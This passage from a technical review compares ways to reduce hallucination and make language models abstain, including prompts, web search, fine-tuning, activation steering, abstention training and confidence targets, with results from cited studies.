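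The instruction made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each decline one of the ten answerable questions, a fault the check avoided. But when two sources conflicted, both models usually picked one and gave its answer consistently, in words that appeared in the text, so the check let through seven of ten hallucinations.

A second test used 100 questions without any text and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 of them with the instruction and on all 100 with the check. Without a text, C is always 0, so a reply passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. The check therefore blocks most answers from memory, and the test does not measure whether the blocked answers are wrong. The check could suit a company that wants answers only from its own documents, but it would work poorly for questions the model has to answer from memory, such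 as those about birthdays.

### Web search

Unlike the other methods, web search can turn an abstention into a right answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA. An instruction to abstain could not produce this result, because abstaining adds no right answers. About 3% of the test's questions contain errors, so little room for improvement remains.

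Short questions with one clear answer are the easiest case for web search, so Fan and colleagues wrote 950 harder opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked follow-up questions, and the model under test had to cite sources for its claims. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2's rate with search was also about 30%. Newer models may do better.

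Most of these rates are shares of individual claims, so they are not comparable with false-answer rates on quiz questions. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not exist or does not support it. For example, search helped one model find and correctly cite the SimpleQA paper, but the model still described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although its designers chose questions whose answers should not change.

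Search can also make models less likely to abstain when it does not find the right page. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that models may treat any text they are given as a reason to answer, so it is still useful to instruct them to check whether the retrieved page answers the question.

The same tools can check a reply after the model has written it. To grade the conversations, Fan and colleagues built a program that extracts each claim, searches for the cited source, reads it and checks whether the source supports the claim. Its verdicts matched human judgements on 87.9% of about 120 claims. The searches for ten replies cost about $0.11, not including the language model that did the judging. An application could run such a check before showing a reply. Unlike repeated sampling, it could catch a false claim that the model makes every time.

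### Fine-tuning and switching models

Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. This changes the copy's weights without revealing them to the customer. To teach the model to admit ignorance, the customer would test it on many questions, keep the right answers, replace the wrong ones with "I don't know", and submit the results as training examples.

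The training examples have to match what the model knows, because teaching it to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered encourages over-abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, note that such labels are costly to collect and specific to one version of the model. A customer may therefore have to repeat the work after an update, as with a prompt search. The training experiments described below all used open models, so they are only indirect evidence of what a customer of a closed model would get.

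Switching to another model requires no training and may have a larger effect than any change of wording, as the gap between the Gemini and GPT models on AA-Omniscience suggests. Models can also differ greatly when the prompt does not mention abstention. Brzezinka (2026, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*) asked four open models about real and invented Polish people and cities. Three never declined in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, declined 62% of the time for invented names and 44% for real ones. It declined much more often for real people than for cities, so part of its caution seems to be a general reluctance to describe people.

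A new model may of course cost more, be worse at the user's main task or need its own prompt.

### Steering a model's activations

A developer with access to the weights can intervene before the model writes its reply. In steering, the developer averages the model's activations for each of two kinds of question, such as those about familiar and unfamiliar people, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. Adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction from the activations while the model runs can change how it responds.

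Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B on questions about athletes, 42 in each group. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering the other way reduced the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Steering here mostly worked like an extreme prompt, moving the operating point so far that the model declined questions about athletes it knew or answered questions about athletes who did not exist.

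*Dr. No* tries to be more selective. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method finds the features most strongly associated with abstaining or answering, then strengthens the abstention features and weakens the answering features. A gate applies more steering to questions that already activate the abstention features.

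These are the results for a small model on UNK-VQA, a set of questions about images:

| | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 29.2% | 48.4% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% |
| Steering and abstention prompt | 4.0% | 95.8% |

Steering kept a much better balance than the prompt, but it beat a threshold that needs no weights by only about 2 points in each column. The comparison also favours steering somewhat, because the researchers tuned its strength on validation questions and apparently used a single fixed wording for the prompt.

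The same prompt did much better on another image test, which has three parts and gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly and also abstains on its unanswerable counterpart.

| Fault in the unanswerable twin | No change | Abstention prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 30.2% |
| Options do not fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
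| Question does not fit the image | 53.4% | 52.3% | 57.6% |

The text of *Dr. No* describes steering as better than the prompt on all three parts, but by these scores it does better on only one. An instruction can therefore control a model crudely on one set of questions and well on another.

Steering a model along a direction that predicts its errors may also do nothing to correct them. Roy and colleagues steered their seven small models along the direction their probes had found, at six strengths, and none of the wrong answers became right. This is unsurprising when the model lacks the fact, because a direction that indicates doubt about a birthday does not contain the date.

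The experiment leaves open whether steering can make a model abstain. Roy and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it contained the right answer, so "I don't know" would have been a failure. They also steered one layer at a single position in the text, whereas Brzezinka steered one layer throughout the reply.

### Training a model to abstain

Training can build an adjustable control over refusals into the model. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with one of two special tokens, one before refusals and the other before answers. The probability of the refusal token indicates how strongly the model leans towards refusing. A user can set how probable that token must be for the model to refuse, and lowering this threshold makes the model refuse more often without further training.

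Another version used a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal, so that incomplete requests, for example, could have a different setting from unsafe ones. The developer of a closed model could offer such settings without releasing the weights, but users cannot add them themselves.

More recent methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones while the model practises. Zhang and colleagues asked whether such training teaches a model which questions to decline or simply improves its answers. They split the false-answer rate at coverage c into three parts:

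false-answer rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate without abstention. G_ans is the net number of answers the training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions on questions the original model got wrong.

With prompt A, the model in the invented example answered 70% of the questions, and 250 of its 300 abstentions prevented an error. If r₀ = 0.5 and the answers don't change, the formula gives an error rate among answered questions of 0.5/0.7 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.83, or 36%, as before. If training also corrected 35 of the 700 answers, the rate would fall to 31% even if the model got no better at choosing which questions to decline.

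This is roughly what happened with TruthRL, one of the leading methods. Averaged over three small open models and three sets of factual questions, 84% of the questions it declined to answer were ones the original model had got wrong. Using semantic entropy to decide which of the original model's answers to withhold gave 85%. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, with a net gain of about 5 correct answers per 100 questions answered.

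Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models only to answer correctly and used an external threshold to decide when they should abstain. The table shows average false-answer rates. Within each row, coverage is the same for all four systems.

| Abstention training | Trained to abstain | Original model, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
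| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

The second column of results matters most for users of closed models, because sampling from the original model requires no change to the weights. It beat two of the three methods that train the model to abstain. If this holds for larger models, a user who can afford repeated replies may not lose much by being unable to train the model. A probe gave the best results in every row, but it needs access to the activations.

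Abstention training also tends to fix a model's coverage, the share of questions it answers, whereas a threshold applied outside the model can be set anywhere. When Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases.

### Training a model to follow a confidence target

Ideally, a model told to "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" would do exactly that. Earlier attempts to train such a model failed because it behaved the same whatever confidence target the prompt gave. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in a common training method.

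The method collects a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight replies are right and two are wrong. The penalty for each wrong reply is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%, but after the division each right reply scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73 in both cases. Different targets can lead to different scores only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

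He and colleagues removed the division. The huge penalties for high targets could then dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all rewards for those targets, including the reward for a right answer. This leaves the break-even point unchanged.

The new method partly worked. Averaged over eight tests, raising the target accuracy in the prompt from 10% to 90% made a small Qwen model abstain on 49% of questions instead of 19%. The accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On contest maths, the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones, so the model had become more selective as well as more cautious.

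Putting a confidence target in the prompt worked much less well on questions about obscure facts. The larger of the two Qwen models in the study got 8.3% of SimpleQA Verified right when it had to answer everything. Even with a target in the prompt, only about 9% of its answers were right on average, judging by its reported shortfall from the targets. Its score was negative, so declining every question would have scored higher. He et al. suggest that the model lacks the facts to answer such questions, so a confidence target can't help much.

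Despite its limits, this experiment makes the distinction between prompting and changing the weights less clear. The user still controls the model through the prompt, but the prompt has this effect because of the training.

### Errors that look like knowledge

Some errors remain hard to detect even with full access to a model. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago, and it produces this answer in much the same way as it recalls a correct fact about him. The process is different when the model makes up a birthplace for someone it has hardly encountered.

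To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant that the answer depended on something the model had learned about that person. By this test, about 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors came from learned associations, rising to about 29% for the most popular subjects.

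Probes were good at detecting errors unless a strong association lay behind them. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best probe identified the wrong one 93% of the time when the error had no strong association behind it and 69% when it had one, compared with 50% for guessing. Token probability identified it 86% and 49% of the time, so it was no better than guessing for errors based on associations. Methods that compare repeated answers also had difficulty with these errors.

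Training had the same weakness. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly without relying on a strong association, and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to the same kind of error. But it declined 28% of those where its error was based on an association and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly, so it did no better on association-based errors than if it had refused at random. Training directly on these errors raised the 28% only to 33%.

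The study covered two small open models and did not test stated confidence, so closed models may do better. But it suggests a limit for every method that relies on the model's own words or activations. Checking an outside source, such as a page that gives Obama's birthplace, avoids this limit.

### Is prompting the main means?

Prompting is the main means in that it is available on every closed model and cheap to use. The search for a better instruction is done once, and in the earlier example it took about 7,700 replies. Taking five extra samples per question would use as many replies after 1,540 questions, and every further question would add five more. For a busy service with short questions, it makes sense to improve the prompt first.

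Many of the alternatives also depend on the prompt. A threshold on stated confidence requires a prompt that asks the model how confident it is, and a model with web search needs instructions for when the pages lack the answer. So users usually choose what to add to a prompt rather than whether to use one.

Other methods are sometimes more effective than prompting. Changing the model can reduce guessing far more than most instructions do, and web search can provide facts the model lacks. A threshold lets the user directly set what share of questions is answered, which announcing points or penalties in the prompt does not reliably achieve. No study has compared all these methods on the same closed model and the same questions, so they cannot yet be reliably ranked in general.

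The evidence is mixed on whether open weights would offer much better control, as the claim also seems to assume. Steering often changes how often a model abstains more than how well it picks the questions to abstain on, and much of the benefit of training a model to abstain comes from better answers. The developer's own training probably matters most, as the fall in guessing by Google's models suggests. Outsiders cannot do that training, but they can benefit from it by choosing a different model.
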